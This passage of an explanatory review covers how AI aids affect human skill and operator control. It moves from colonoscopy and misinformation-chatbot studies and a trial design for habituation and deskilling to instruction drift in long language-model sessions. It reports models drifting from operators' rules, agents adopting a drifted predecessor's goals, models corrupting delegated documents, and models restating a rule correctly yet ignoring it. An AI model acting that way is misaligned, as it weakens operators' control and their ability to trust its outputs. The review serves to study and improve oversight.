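The Norwegian trial could also have missed a real loss. For the experienced doctors, the odds of finding a polyp after the AI was removed were 0.93 times the original odds, with a confidence interval from 0.76 to 1.12. The low end corresponds to a fall from 28% to about 23%, nearly as large as the one in Poland. The measure also excludes polyps smaller than 5 mm, which may be the ones the Polish doctors found less often. The inexperienced doctors performed their final colonoscopies in the study an average of about two years after their first, so ordinary learning could have offset any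 harm.

### Four weeks of dialogues about fake news

*Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (Rani, Danry and colleagues, 2026) tested unaided judgment at the start and end of each session. Sixty-seven people took part in three sessions over four weeks. In each session, they judged whether four news headlines, shown with pictures, were real or fake. They then discussed the same items with a chatbot based on GPT-4o, which searched the web and tried to persuade them of the right answer. Afterward, they judged those items again and then assessed new ones without help.

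Accuracy on the discussed items rose by about 21 percentage points. But on the new items that followed the dialogue, accuracy was 15.3 points lower in the last session than in the first. Participants became worse at spotting fakes, while their accuracy on real items stayed about the same. Their accuracy before talking to the chatbot in each session fell by 6.8 points over the four weeks, though chance could explain this change (p = 0.127).

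Rani and colleagues infer that people partly recovered between sessions, and that the larger decline reflects dependence or tiredness right after using the AI. This fits the idea that the Polish decline was temporary. However, the two declines differ by 8.5 points, and each has a margin of error of more than 8 points, so the difference could be due to chance. The study also had no group that did the task without a chatbot, so some of the decline may come from people losing interest in a repetitive task.

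The researchers also counted phrases such as "you're right" and "that makes sense" and found that agreement with the chatbot rose from 20.9% in the first session to 28.5% in the last. Phrases that expressed the participants' own thinking stayed at about 7%. One participant wrote that the chatbot had checked the sources, "so I was fairly passive in this process".

More agreement may not be a bad sign here, because the researchers had already removed the six items that the chatbot misjudged. It usually argued for the right answer, so participants had good reason to agree. Their share of questioning phrases also rose, from 12.8% to 15.6%. The stronger evidence of dependence is that agreement grew while accuracy on new fakes fell. Some participants didn't notice any loss. Eighteen of the 67 grew more confident over the month that the AI was teaching them, although the group as a whole had not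 improved.

People did somewhat better on later fakes if the chatbot had asked them guiding questions. This result (p = 0.047) is tentative because the researchers tested many conversational strategies. The benefit may also fade. In *Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement*, de Jong (2026) warns that people may come to answer such prompts automatically, or think critically only when prompted. Most studies of AI-assisted decisions last a single session, which is too short to detect this. De Jong points out that even the longer studies mostly track whether people rely on the AI appropriately, not whether they can still reason without it.

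### Four effects of an aid

Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, set out what a trial would have to measure. An operator's performance depends on whether she has the aid now and whether she had it in the past. In a simplified version of their notation, Yₜ(past, now) is the average result of the operators' decisions at time t. "Past" is 1 if they had the aid for all their earlier decisions and 0 if they had it for none, and "now" is 1 if they have it for the decision at time t and 0 if they do not.

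- **Global effect:** τₜ = Yₜ(1, 1) − Yₜ(0, 0). This compares always having the aid with never having it.
- **Immediate effect:** δₜ = Yₜ(0, 1) − Yₜ(0, 0). This compares operators using the aid for the first time with operators who have never used it.
- **Habituation effect:** Δₜ = Yₜ(1, 1) − Yₜ(0, 1). This compares operators long used to the aid with operators using it for the first time.
- **Skilling effect:** λₜ = Yₜ(1, 0) − Yₜ(0, 0). This compares operators who have just lost the aid with operators who never had it. A negative value means that they have lost skill, and a positive value means that the aid has taught them something.

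Adding the immediate and habituation effects cancels the term Yₜ(0, 1), which leaves the global effect:

τₜ = δₜ + Δₜ

Suppose radiologists at a hospital read scans with the following accuracy.

| | Without the tool now | With the tool now |
|---|---|---|
| Never had the tool before | 80% | 86% |
| Always had the tool before | 75% | 78% |

The tool adds 6 points at first use, but habituation then takes away 8. The global effect is therefore 6 − 8 = −2, and the hospital would have done better without the tool. A trial with first-time users would have measured only the 6-point gain.

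The skilling effect in this example is 75 − 80 = −5 percentage points. If the hospital's managers test the tool by switching it off for a week, accuracy falls from 78% to 75%, so the tool appears to add 3 points. They would keep it, although their radiologists would have been more accurate, at 80%, had they never adopted it.

Separating the effects also helps in choosing a remedy. If an aid does harm at first but habituation improves results, operators need practice before they use it on real cases. If it helps at first and habituation reduces the benefit, operators may have begun to accept all of its advice or to ignore all of it. Both habits can produce effects with the same signs, so Wang and Baiocchi recommend interviewing operators as well.

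They also propose looking at cases in which operators change their answer to match the recommendation after seeing it. In the example, suppose that radiologists at first do this in 10% of cases, and that 80% of these changes are right. They gain 8 percentage points and lose 2, a net gain of 6. Once habituated, they change their answer in 20% of cases, but only 45% of the changes are right. They now gain 9 points and lose 11, a net loss of 2. This calculation assumes that nobody abandons a right answer just because the tool also gave it.

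An aid's value can also change for reasons unrelated to habit. At the first decision, nobody has any past exposure, so the global effect equals the immediate effect. The change since then is therefore

τₜ − τ₁ = (δₜ − δ₁) + Δₜ

If the tool added 9 points when the hospital introduced it but would add only 6 for a first-time user today, perhaps because the patients have changed, the immediate effect has fallen by 3 points. Habituation accounts for the other 8 points of the fall from +9 to −2. Researchers cannot separate the two causes in records like those of the lung scans, in which radiologists rejected fewer of the AI's flags over time, without first-time users for comparison.

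### Starting and stopping at different times

To estimate all four effects, a trial needs every combination of past and present use at the same time. Wang and Baiocchi adapt the stepped wedge trial, in which groups start a treatment at different dates until everyone has it. In their "stepped double wedge", other groups begin with the aid and lose it at different dates. Some operators have it throughout, and some never have it. A random draw decides who follows which path. With four periods, there are eight paths:

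| Path | Period 1 | Period 2 | Period 3 | Period 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always | AI | AI | AI | AI |
| Stops in period 4 | AI | AI | AI | – |
| Stops in period 3 | AI | AI | – | – |
| Stops in period 2 | AI | – | – | – |
| Never | – | – | – | – |
| Starts in period 4 | – | – | – | AI |
| Starts in period 3 | – | – | AI | AI |
| Starts in period 2 | – | AI | AI | AI |

In period 3, operators on the "always" and "stops in period 4" paths have used the aid without a break (the habituated set), while those on the "never" and "starts in period 4" paths have not used it (the unexposed set). Comparing the two sets gives the global effect. Operators who start in period 3 are using the aid for the first time. Comparing them with the unexposed set gives the immediate effect, and comparing the habituated set with them gives the habituation effect. Comparing operators who stop in period 3, and so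 have just lost the aid, with the unexposed set gives the skilling effect.

This design would have answered the main objections to the Polish study. The influx of new patients when Poland suspended screening would have reached doctors on every path, so nobody could have mistaken it for an effect of the AI. But all four centres introduced the AI within three weeks of one another. Even delaying it by a few months at two of them would have shown whether detection also fell where nobody had used the AI, although four centres are too few for a precise answer.

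In the original design, each period is a single decision. A hospital would more likely use periods of weeks or months, so "first use" would mean the first week or month. If doctors adapt within days, the estimate of the immediate effect would include part of the habituation effect.

### Why randomising case by case gives the wrong answer

A simpler trial would switch the aid on or off at random for each case. Every operator would then work both with and without it, which cancels out differences in ability between operators. This design works well for a drug that affects only the patient who takes it, but an operator remembers earlier cases, so using the aid in one case can affect how they perform in later cases without it.

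If the tool is on for half of the cases, every radiologist soon has about half the exposure of someone who always uses it. If we ignore the loss of unaided skill for now and assume that half the exposure produces half the habituation effect in the earlier example (−4 points instead of −8), the trial would show a benefit of 6 − 4 = +2 points, while the true effect of always using the tool is 6 − 8 = −2 points. Adding more cases would make the trial's estimate more precise but would not correct this error.

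Loss of skill makes this worse, because the unaided cases no longer show how radiologists would perform if they had never had the tool. If half the exposure makes them lose half of the 5 points, their unaided accuracy falls from 80% to 77.5%. Their accuracy with the tool is 82%, so the measured benefit is 4.5 points.

The Polish centres may be a real example, since they switched the AI on and off by date. Days with the AI show a benefit of 3 points over days without it (25.3% against 22.4%), but a loss of 3 points compared with the period before it arrived (25.3% against 28.4%). Chance could explain either difference. If the AI weakened the doctors' unaided work, the first comparison overstates the AI's benefit, and Budzyń and colleagues suspect that the same effect inflated the benefit in earlier randomised trials. If the new patients caused the fall in unaided results, the first comparison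 is the better one.

Wang and Baiocchi calculated the error for three simple models of how behaviour adapts. They left out any loss of skill. In the model of automation bias, operators become more likely to agree with the aid the more they have used it. In a long trial, the average estimate differs from the true global effect by

−(1 − p)(2μ − 1)β

where p is the share of cases with the aid, μ is the aid's accuracy, and β is how much full exposure raises the probability of agreeing with it. If p is 0.5, μ is 0.9 and β is 0.2, the trial's estimate is 8 points too low.

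So the trial underestimates the aid when operators develop automation bias. In the model, they come to agree more often with an aid that is right nine times in ten, whether or not it is right in the case at hand, and this raises their average accuracy. A positive habituation effect can therefore conceal a loss of control, because operators can stop catching errors while their accuracy steadily improves. An employer that measured only average accuracy would miss this, so a trial of this kind should also include a wrong-advice test.

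In another model, operators learn when to trust the aid, and with the same numbers the estimate is 10 points too low. If they instead lose patience with the aid after each mistake, the estimate is less than 1 point too high. The direction of the error depends on how people adapt, so an analyst cannot correct for it without already knowing how they adapt.

### Few trials look for these effects, and the design is costly

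Wang and Baiocchi reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithm-assisted decisions, from papers published between January 2023 and June 2026. Only 51 of them (18.6%) examined how the effect changed with repeated use or what remained after the aid was removed. Three-quarters took place in a laboratory or used invented cases, and the median participant made 28 decisions. A radiologist who reads 50 scans a day would pass that number on her first day with the tool. The count of 51 is approximate because an AI research tool first classified the trials and one person then checked its answers, changing the one on repeated exposure for 36 trials.

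The double wedge needs many operators. With 100 doctors and four periods, Wang and Baiocchi's allocation formula puts about 18 on the "never" path, 15 on the "always" path and between 8 and 15 on each of the others. To estimate the skilling effect in period 3, the trial would compare about nine doctors with 32. Doctors differ widely to begin with. Before they had AI, the six experienced Norwegians found polyps in 11.6% to 37.3% of their patients. If doctors' rates typically vary by 10 points around the average, the margin of error for that comparison is about 7 points either way, however many patients each doctor sees. The trial could miss a fall as large as the Polish one. It would help to measure each doctor's rate beforehand and compare the changes.

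A simpler trial that assigns operators to always or never having the aid can use all of them to estimate the global effect, but it cannot separate the other three effects. Another simple design, randomising case by case, gives a biased but less variable estimate, which can be closer to the truth in a small trial. In Wang and Baiocchi's simulations of automation bias, the double wedge had the smaller overall error only with more than about 175 operators when past exposure had a strong influence, and more than about 3,700 when it had a weak one. The median trial in their review had 89 operators.

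The trial also has to last long enough for habits to form, and the hospital has to withhold the aid from some doctors throughout. If the aid is good, their patients lose out. Doctors also talk to one another, so a colleague's complaints about the tool could influence someone who hasn't tried it. Wang and Baiocchi suggest assigning whole sites to each path in that case, which requires an even larger trial. As AI spreads, it will also become harder to find doctors who have never used it. Measuring a skilling effect requires them for comparison, because a doctor who has stopped using a tool may still be influenced by it.

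The model must stay the same throughout the trial. If the supplier updates it in period 3, operators who have used it from the start will be used to the old version, and the difference between them and first-time users will reflect both long use and the update. Freezing the software for a year avoids this, but by then the hospital may want to buy a newer version, to which the results do not apply.

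Language models are an even poorer fit because they produce long texts instead of a single recommendation, their output depends on what the user types, and it can change as the model accumulates context about that user. Wang and Baiocchi leave open how to define the four effects when the person and the model adapt to each other.

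## Long working sessions with a language model

A diagnostic tool gives a radiologist a separate recommendation for each scan, but when someone writes a book or a program with a language model, each answer depends on everything in the session so far. A small departure from the original instructions can therefore carry over into later answers. Drift is the growing gap, over a long session, between what the operator asked for and what the model produces. It can weaken the operator's control even if her skill and attention stay the same.

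### A book written in one session

In *Semantic Drift and the Stability of Operator Control*, Kaluzhsky and Efirov (2026) studied drift in a two-month writing project. An operator used a reasoning model, which writes out intermediate steps before it answers, to produce a monograph of about 120,000 words in 14 chapters, all in one continuous session. The operator's input for each chapter could be any length in group A but was always 5,000 tokens in group B. The researchers compared five sessions from each group, but they do not name the model or report how many people took part.

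In group A, the operator's input fell from 5,800 tokens for the first chapter to 700 for the last, while the model's output, including its hidden reasoning, rose from 7,200 to 22,400. The researchers also calculated an index of similarity between the text and the operator's original requirements. It adds points for shared features and subtracts points for missing or new ones. Over the 14 chapters, the index fell from 0.88 to 0.03 in group A and from 0.85 to 0.05 in group B.

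According to Kaluzhsky and Efirov, the turning point came at chapter 4, but the operator did not notice the drift until chapter 6.

### The control stability coefficient

They measure the operator's control with a "control stability coefficient". In slightly simpler notation, it is

K = h / (h + m) × [1 − 0.12 ln(1 + C/12,000) − 0.08H]

- **h** is the number of tokens that the operator writes for the chapter.
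- **m** is the number of tokens that the model generates, including hidden reasoning.
- **C** is the number of tokens already in the session.
- **H** is the attention entropy, which measures how widely the model spreads its attention over the earlier text.

The fraction h / (h + m) is the operator's share of the new text. The part in square brackets reduces that share as the session gets longer and the model's attention spreads out. The reduction for length is 8% with 12,000 tokens of earlier text and 29% with 120,000. Kaluzhsky and Efirov treat 0.35 as the critical value, below which the operator is losing control.

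The term in brackets cannot exceed 1, so K cannot exceed the operator's share of the tokens. If an operator gives a 200-token instruction and the model follows it perfectly in a 2,000-token answer, her share is 200/2,200, so K is at most about 0.09. To keep K above 0.35, she would have to write about 1,080 tokens for every 2,000 she receives.

K can also be high when the operator has no control. Suppose she opens a new session, pastes in a 20,000-token report and asks for a summary in French, and the model replies with 1,000 tokens in English. Her share is 0.95, and with so little earlier text K could be almost as high. K depends mainly on how much text each side produced, whereas Douer and Meyer's entropy-based share at least compares the operator's choice with the aid's advice.

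This matters in practice because Kaluzhsky and Efirov want K to trigger a correction. When K is below 0.35, their design would alter the model's internal activity at paragraph breaks to push it towards stricter compliance, more strongly as K falls. The operator's 200-token instruction would trigger this correction at more than half its full strength, even though the model had done exactly what she asked.

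### Checking the published figures

Several published values do not follow from the formula. For group A, the article gives h and m for every chapter, which is enough to calculate C. Setting H to zero, its lowest possible value, then gives the highest K that the formula allows. In chapter 2, the operator wrote 5,100 of the 13,000 new tokens, a share of 0.392. With 13,000 tokens of earlier text, the bracketed term is at most 0.912, so K is at most 0.358, but the article reports 0.3801.

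| Chapter | Operator's tokens | Model's tokens | K reported | Highest K possible | Similarity | Operator's rating (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5,800 | 7,200 | 0.446 | 0.446 | 0.88 | 4.8 |
| 2 | 5,100 | 7,900 | 0.380 | 0.358 | 0.74 | 4.6 |
| 3 | 4,200 | 8,100 | 0.341 | 0.294 | 0.55 | 4.2 |
| 4 | 3,900 | 8,900 | 0.291 | 0.252 | 0.42 | 3.5 |
| 5 | 3,100 | 9,500 | 0.231 | 0.197 | 0.31 | 2.9 |
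| 6 | 2,800 | 11,400 | 0.174 | 0.154 | 0.26 | 2.1 |
| 7 | 2,100 | 13,100 | 0.111 | 0.105 | 0.19 | 1.8 |
| 10 | 1,100 | 17,200 | 0.039 | 0.042 | 0.06 | 1.1 |
| 14 | 700 | 22,400 | 0.027 | 0.020 | 0.03 | 1.0 |

The reported value is above the maximum in eight of the 14 chapters (2 to 7, 13 and 14). A misprint in the constant 0.12 is unlikely to explain this, because the value for chapter 3 would require a constant of about 0.001. The value for chapter 1 is possible only if the attention entropy was exactly zero, which would mean that all of the model's attention was on a single token.

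The description of the turning point does not match the table either. According to the text, similarity fell below 0.35 at chapter 4, but the table gives 0.42 for chapter 4 and 0.31 for chapter 5. The text also has an index of revisions doubling at chapter 4, but the index rose from 12 to 19 there and had doubled, from 6 to 12, at chapter 3.

Kaluzhsky and Efirov report that K crosses 0.35 in chapter 3, well before the operator notices anything, and they present it as an early warning. But the operator's raw share of the tokens crosses 0.35 in the same chapter, so counting tokens would have given the same warning.

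### Operator effort as a cause

Kaluzhsky and Efirov attribute the loss of control to the model's architecture, which they believe gives new instructions less and less weight as earlier text accumulates. The operator in group A may instead have lost control by putting in less work, but they reject this explanation because K also fell in group B, where the input stayed at 5,000 tokens.

However, K tends to fall in any long session, because C always grows. The decline in similarity is better evidence of drift, because that index does not automatically fall as a session gets longer. Even so, part of the decline may not be drift. An author's plans change over two months, and the operator may have wanted a late chapter to depart from the original requirements.

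Fixing the number of tokens also does not hold the operator's effort constant. An operator can stop reading the chapters closely and still reach 5,000 tokens by pasting in old passages. The article gives neither revisions nor operator ratings for group B, so readers cannot tell how hard that operator was working.

The comparison between the groups suggests that effort mattered. Similarity was higher in group B from chapter 2 onwards, and by chapter 8 it was 0.27 in group B and 0.14 in group A, whose operator was by then writing only 1,900 tokens. Kaluzhsky and Efirov attribute group A's faster decline to its larger starting input, but group A's input exceeded 5,000 tokens only in the first two chapters. In their discussion, they also mention conditions in which the operator "intentionally does not force" the model to keep to the boundaries. In their conclusion, they make the weaker claim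 that saving effort was not the *only* cause, which is easier to accept.

Group B's coefficients raise a further doubt. The article reports a K of 0.031 for chapter 14. If the model had written as much as in group A, with attention entropy near zero, K would have been about 0.12. The model may have written far more in group B, but the article does not report how much it wrote there.

### What the operator noticed

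The finding about late awareness does not depend on K, so these problems affect it less than the other findings. By chapter 4, similarity had fallen by more than half, but the operator's rating was still 3.5 out of 5. Kaluzhsky and Efirov think the fluency of the text hid the change. This is plausible, since smooth prose gives a reader little reason to reread the original brief. The finding also fits the Delft driving study, in which people's sense of control was a poor guide to how they were driving.

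The size of the delay is uncertain. The researchers collected the rating before each chapter, so the 3.5 for chapter 4 reflects the operator's view after reading chapter 3. That timing alone would produce a lag of one chapter. The article also describes the rating variously as attention, awareness and the judged level of control. If the revisions were the operator's own, the operator was already correcting more faults by chapter 3. The study suggests that someone can repair individual paragraphs for weeks without asking whether the book is still the one they planned, but one project with inconsistent figures cannot establish how common this is.

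### Drift that levels off

Kaluzhsky and Efirov took their equation for drift from *Drift No More?* (Dongre, Rossi and colleagues, 2025), whose conclusion is much more optimistic. In its experiments, drift settled at a steady level instead of growing without limit.

Dongre and colleagues measure drift by comparing a model with a reference model, GPT-4.1, which has the user's original goal and the same conversation to work from. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token. Drift at a given turn is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two models' probabilities:

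D = Σ q(x) ln [q(x) / p(x)]

Here q(x) is the probability the tested model gives to token x, and p(x) is the probability the reference model gives to it. Suppose the operator has asked for bullet points, and an answer can begin with either a bullet or an ordinary sentence. The reference model gives the bullet 90% and the sentence 10%, while the tested model gives each 50%. Then D = 0.5 ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 ln(0.5/0.1), or about 0.51. If both models gave the same probabilities, D would be zero.

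A model can differ from GPT-4.1 and still do what the operator wants. It might write equally good bullet points in different words, and D would then be above zero from the first turn. The change in D over a session is therefore more informative than its level. Kaluzhsky and Efirov replace the reference model with the operator's "specified strategy", but they do not explain how a strategy assigns probabilities to tokens, and they report no values of D.

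The equation for how drift changes from one turn to the next is

Dₜ₊₁ = Dₜ + g(Dₜ) + ηₜ − δₜ

where g is the systematic change, η is random noise and δ is the effect of a reminder or other correction. If g is positive when drift is low and negative when drift is high, it pulls drift back towards a level in between. This pull is the restoring force. One possible source is the original instruction, which is still in the conversation and still influences each answer.

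To estimate the force, Dongre and colleagues fit a straight line to the change in drift at each turn:

Dₜ₊₁ − Dₜ = a + bDₜ

Drift stops changing when a + bD = 0, so the equilibrium is −a/b. If a is 4 and b is −0.5, the equilibrium is 8, and half of the remaining gap closes at each turn. A session that starts with a drift of 2 moves to 5, then 6.5, then 7.25. One that starts at 12 moves to 10, then 9, then 8.5.

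If the operator restates her instructions once and drift falls from 8 to 5, it climbs back toward 8, reaching 6.5 and then 7.25. To lower the equilibrium, she has to keep correcting the model. If a reminder at every turn reduces a from 4 to 3, the equilibrium falls from 8 to 6.

A system can reach a stable equilibrium without reaching its target. For example, a model that exceeds the word limit by 50 words in every answer is stable but consistently misses the limit.

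### What reminders did

Dongre and colleagues tested the idea in two settings. In one, a model rewrote a passage over eight turns. It had to write exactly three bullet points in a formal academic tone and stay within a word limit, while later messages asked for a more conversational style or a personal anecdote. In one example with a 130-word limit, the small model Llama 3.1 8B wrote 118 words, then 170, then 160, and then 125 after a reminder.

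In the other setting, the tested model played a customer with a fixed goal, such as exchanging a keyboard or booking a flight, and talked to a customer-service agent. The researchers restated the goal at turns 4 and 7.

| Model playing the customer | Average drift without reminders | With reminders | Quality score (1–5) without reminders | With reminders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.8 | 5.4 | 2.8 | 3.3 |
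| Qwen 2 7B | 6.8 | 6.4 | 2.9 | 3.4 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 6.9 | 6.1 | 2.7 | 3.4 |

Reminders reduced average drift by 6% to 12%, and another language model rated the answers as better aligned with the customer's goal. This is the clearest evidence in the study that reminders help.

The estimated equilibria are less convincing. Although Dongre and colleagues describe a consistent downward shift with reminders, the equilibrium fell from 20.4 to 17.6 for Llama 3.1 8B but rose from 14.8 to 15.7 for the larger Llama 3.1 70B.

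The figure of 17.6 also comes from a line with a slope b of −2.44. At each turn, the distance from equilibrium is multiplied by 1 + b, which here is −1.44. A session one point above equilibrium would be 1.4 points below it at the next turn and 2.1 points above it the turn after. Drift settles only if b is between −2 and 0, so on these figures the reminders would have made the system unstable. It is more likely that the estimate is unreliable, because each line appears to rest on only seven turn-to-turn changes.

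A negative slope is weak evidence of a restoring force. If drift varied randomly around a fixed average, a high value would usually be followed by a lower one, and the fitted slope would be about −1. Three of the six slopes in the study are within 0.05 of that value. This pattern is still evidence against steady growth in drift over eight turns, but it can occur without a force that pulls the model back.

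Dongre and colleagues also derive a limit on how far drift can be from equilibrium. After many turns, the limit approaches (ε − δ) / (1 − λ), where ε is the largest random disturbance, δ is the average strength of the reminders, and λ is a number between 0 and 1. If δ is greater than ε, this limit is negative. A distance can't be negative, so the formula fails in the case where reminders are supposed to work best. They offer it as an aid to interpretation, not a universal law.

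The study's conditions were very different from those of a two-month project. Its sessions had about ten turns at most, the models were small or are now old, and no people took part. In the customer-service setting, the model that drifted was the simulated customer, so the results provide little evidence about whether an assistant keeps to a real person's instructions. In the rewriting task, a model that became more conversational was obeying the newest message. Whether that counts as drift depends on whether the operator meant to replace the old rule or had forgotten it.

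### Long conversations with newer models

Research from 2026 covers much longer sessions and newer models. In conversations, most of the change tends to happen early, at least with the stronger models. Repeated editing of a document gives a worse result.

*ContextEcho* (Ding, Yu and colleagues, 2026) provides the evidence closest to real work. The researchers collected 57 sessions in which people wrote software or did similar work with AI agents. The longest had 2,484 user messages. At several points in each session, the researchers copied the conversation, asked the model an unrelated question in the copy, and discarded the copy so the test could not affect later answers. They compared the replies with those the model gave after meaningless filler text of the same length.

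The tests measured whether a model's tone changes during a long working session. For example, a model may say in a new chat that it has no preferences, but name a favourite programming language after hours of programming. A judge model scored each reply from 0 to 3, where 3 meant the usual assistant tone. In the test that covered all 57 sessions, the change was already present at the first checkpoint and became slightly smaller later. Coding tools often replace older parts of a long conversation with a summary. Across 169 such replacements, the score changed by only 0.03 on average.

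In September 2026, Ding and colleagues added newer models. The drop in score was 1.20 points for Opus 5 and close to zero for GPT-6, with Fable 5.1 in between. An operator who has learned how one model behaves late in a session may therefore be wrong about the next. The measured drop also depends on which model scores the replies. In the main test, the average drop was 0.165 points when scored by one judge model, but the scores from the five judge models did not all show a drop.

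A change of tone leaves the operator in control if the model still does what the operator asks, so Ding and colleagues also told models to reply with a single command and nothing else. Some older Anthropic models broke this rule much more often after a real session than after filler text, while newer models often followed such strict formats almost perfectly. The real session helped models when they continued the same programming task, because it contained the files and error messages they needed.

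*When LLMs Forget What They Believe* (Zhu and Yuan, 2026) directly tested whether models keep following an operator's rule over a conversation. The operator states a rule at the start, such as answering in exactly three bullet points, and then asks questions that encourage answers that break it. Across seven models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, 90.9% of answers at turn 3 and 90.0% at turn 12 followed the rule and also answered the question.

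A smaller test ran six of these models in longer sessions. They followed the rule in 94.4% of cases at turn 12, 95.8% at turn 30 and 90.3% at turn 50. With 72 answers at each point, the difference between turns 12 and 50 is three answers, which is too small to show a decline or rule one out.

Shorter tests support the same conclusion. *ToolTurns* (2026) gave AI agents a request and then two follow-ups that depended on the conversation so far. Opus 4.8's score fell from 74.7% to about 65% at the first follow-up, then rose to 68.6% at the second. Part of the drop may come from the scoring, because the judge did not see evidence that the agent had gathered earlier. *AMEL* (2026) tested whether a run of mostly negative verdicts sways a model's next verdict, and found that the bias was about as large after 5 earlier messages as after 50. *AMEL* interprets this as consistent with the equilibrium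 that Dongre and colleagues describe.

*SEQUOR* (Canaverde, Alves and colleagues, 2026) reports less reassuring results. It simulated 1,400 conversations of 50 turns each and tested ten models with public weights and Google's small Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite.

| Rules the model had to follow | Average fall in accuracy, turn 1 to turn 50 |
|---|---|
| One rule from the start | 26% |
| Three rules from the start | 38% |
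| One rule, with two more added later | 63% |

The last figure overstates drift, because an answer counted as correct only if it followed every rule in force. A model that follows each rule 85% of the time, independently of the others, follows all three only 61% of the time, even if it does not drift at all. This does not explain the decline with a single rule, but some of that decline may come from how long conversations were shortened. When a conversation became too long for a model to process, Canaverde and colleagues kept only the most recent part, which could remove the message containing the rule.

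Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, the best model in the test, lost no more than 12% with one rule but 40% when rules accumulated. Rules usually accumulate in long projects too, because operators add requirements as they work.

Any tendency to return to the original goal also depends on what the conversation contains. *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) tested AI agents told to maximise profits for a fictional hedge fund. Most of the recent models kept to this goal under pressure to abandon it. But when given the history of a weaker agent that had already drifted, they often adopted its behaviour instead of correcting course. An operator who moves an old session to a better model may therefore carry over the drift.

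### Damage that stays in the document

When an operator sends a file back and forth for editing, errors remain in the file even if every conversation is new. Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, measured this with pairs of edits in which the second should restore the original file. For example, a model splits a set of accounts into one file per expense category, then merges the files back into one list in date order. Each edit took place in a separate session.

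After 20 edits, the three best models (Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4) had lost or corrupted an average of 25% of the content. Most of the 19 models handled Python code well but did serious damage in most other fields. In a longer run with four GPT models, GPT-5.4 preserved about 80% of the content after 10 edits, 73% after 20, 66% after 50 and 59% after 100. The losses slowed, but Laban and colleagues found no sign that they had stopped.

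When a model edits a file over several sessions, nothing brings the file back towards the original. If the model deletes a payment in the third session, the fourth starts from a file without it. In a conversation, by contrast, the model can usually still use the operator's first instruction.

A line fitted to these figures can also suggest an equilibrium that the data don't establish. Applying the method of Dongre and colleagues to GPT-5.4's losses at every tenth edit gives an equilibrium loss of about 41%, but the model had already lost 41% by the 100th edit and was still losing one or two points with every ten edits. When a decline is slowing, the method gives an estimate near the last measurement, whether or not the decline is about to end.

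A long writing project can combine both problems. The growing conversation can weaken the effect of the operator's instructions, and the model builds each chapter on earlier chapters that may already contain errors. The 2026 studies test these problems separately, and none follows the same operator and a current model through months of work, so they don't show whether the decline that Kaluzhsky and Efirov reported would occur today.

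### Restating instructions and starting again

A model that breaks a rule has seldom lost track of it, which is the case where restating the rule helps most. After each failed test, Zhu and Yuan returned to the same point in a copy of the conversation and asked the model to state the rule. It did so correctly in 70 of 79 failures (89%). An operator who checks on a model by asking whether it remembers her instructions could therefore get a correct answer from a model that then ignores them.

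Restating the rule fully restored compliance in about half of the failed cases for Gemini 3.1 Pro, the weakest model. It did so in roughly three-quarters of cases for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which had only 12 and 7 failures respectively. Models had particular trouble with counting rules. At turn 50, they recalled every such rule but broke five out of 24, each time by miscounting within the answer. A reminder does not help a model count, but a simple program that checks the length would catch the error.

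Automatic reminders can reduce the operator's control if nobody keeps them up to date. When the operator had changed a rule but the reminder still contained the old one, models followed the old rule in 74% of cases. After Zhu and Yuan updated the reminder, models never followed the old rule.

Much of a reminder's effect may come from interrupting the session with a clear example, rather than from what the reminder says about the model's role. Ding and colleagues inserted an exchange of about 78 tokens that described the model as an AI assistant without preferences and included an example of a brief answer. This brought nearly every model back to its usual tone. On other formatting tasks, however, an exchange of the same structure that did not mention the assistant's role worked just as well.

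Some developers prefer to restart an agent that has gone off track rather than correct it midway. In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), an interview study from the summer of 2025, one developer said that supplying the right context midway did not get the agent back on track, so they stopped it, rewrote the instructions and restarted. A new session removes the accumulated conversation but does not repair a damaged file. The operator has to restore a version from before the error, which requires knowing when the error occurred.

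Damage to a file can be hard to detect during a long session. In the experiments by Laban and colleagues, about 80% of the damage came from a few edits that each lowered the score by at least 10 points, while many other edits were nearly perfect. An operator who checks one edit in ten would probably miss the bad ones. Comparing the current file with the original at regular intervals would be more reliable, because the damage remains in the file.

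Operators do not always look for such signs. The developers in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* rarely watched their agents at work. Several suspected drift when a session had run unusually long or taken many turns, but session length is a crude signal if most of the change comes early. Operators who check one kind of output carefully may also not check another kind as carefully. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers in August and September 2026 for *From Delegation to Action Approval*. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61% often approved at least one type of action, such as running a command, without looking closely.

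Software might help people notice drift sooner. In *Surfacing Neural Activations Over Multi-Turn Conversation Improves User Calibration*, Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn (2026) had 246 people chat with Llama 3.1 8B for ten minutes and then rate it on traits such as empathy, honesty and toxicity. Some saw a chart that estimated these traits from the model's internal activity and updated after every message. They rated the model more accurately than people who saw a fixed chart or no chart.

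The test favoured the chart, though, because the researchers judged accuracy against the same internal estimates that the chart displayed. Participants could have scored higher by remembering the chart, without understanding the conversation any better. They also weren't given a task at which the model could fail. A stronger test would give people a long task and record whether those with the chart corrected the model earlier than those without it.
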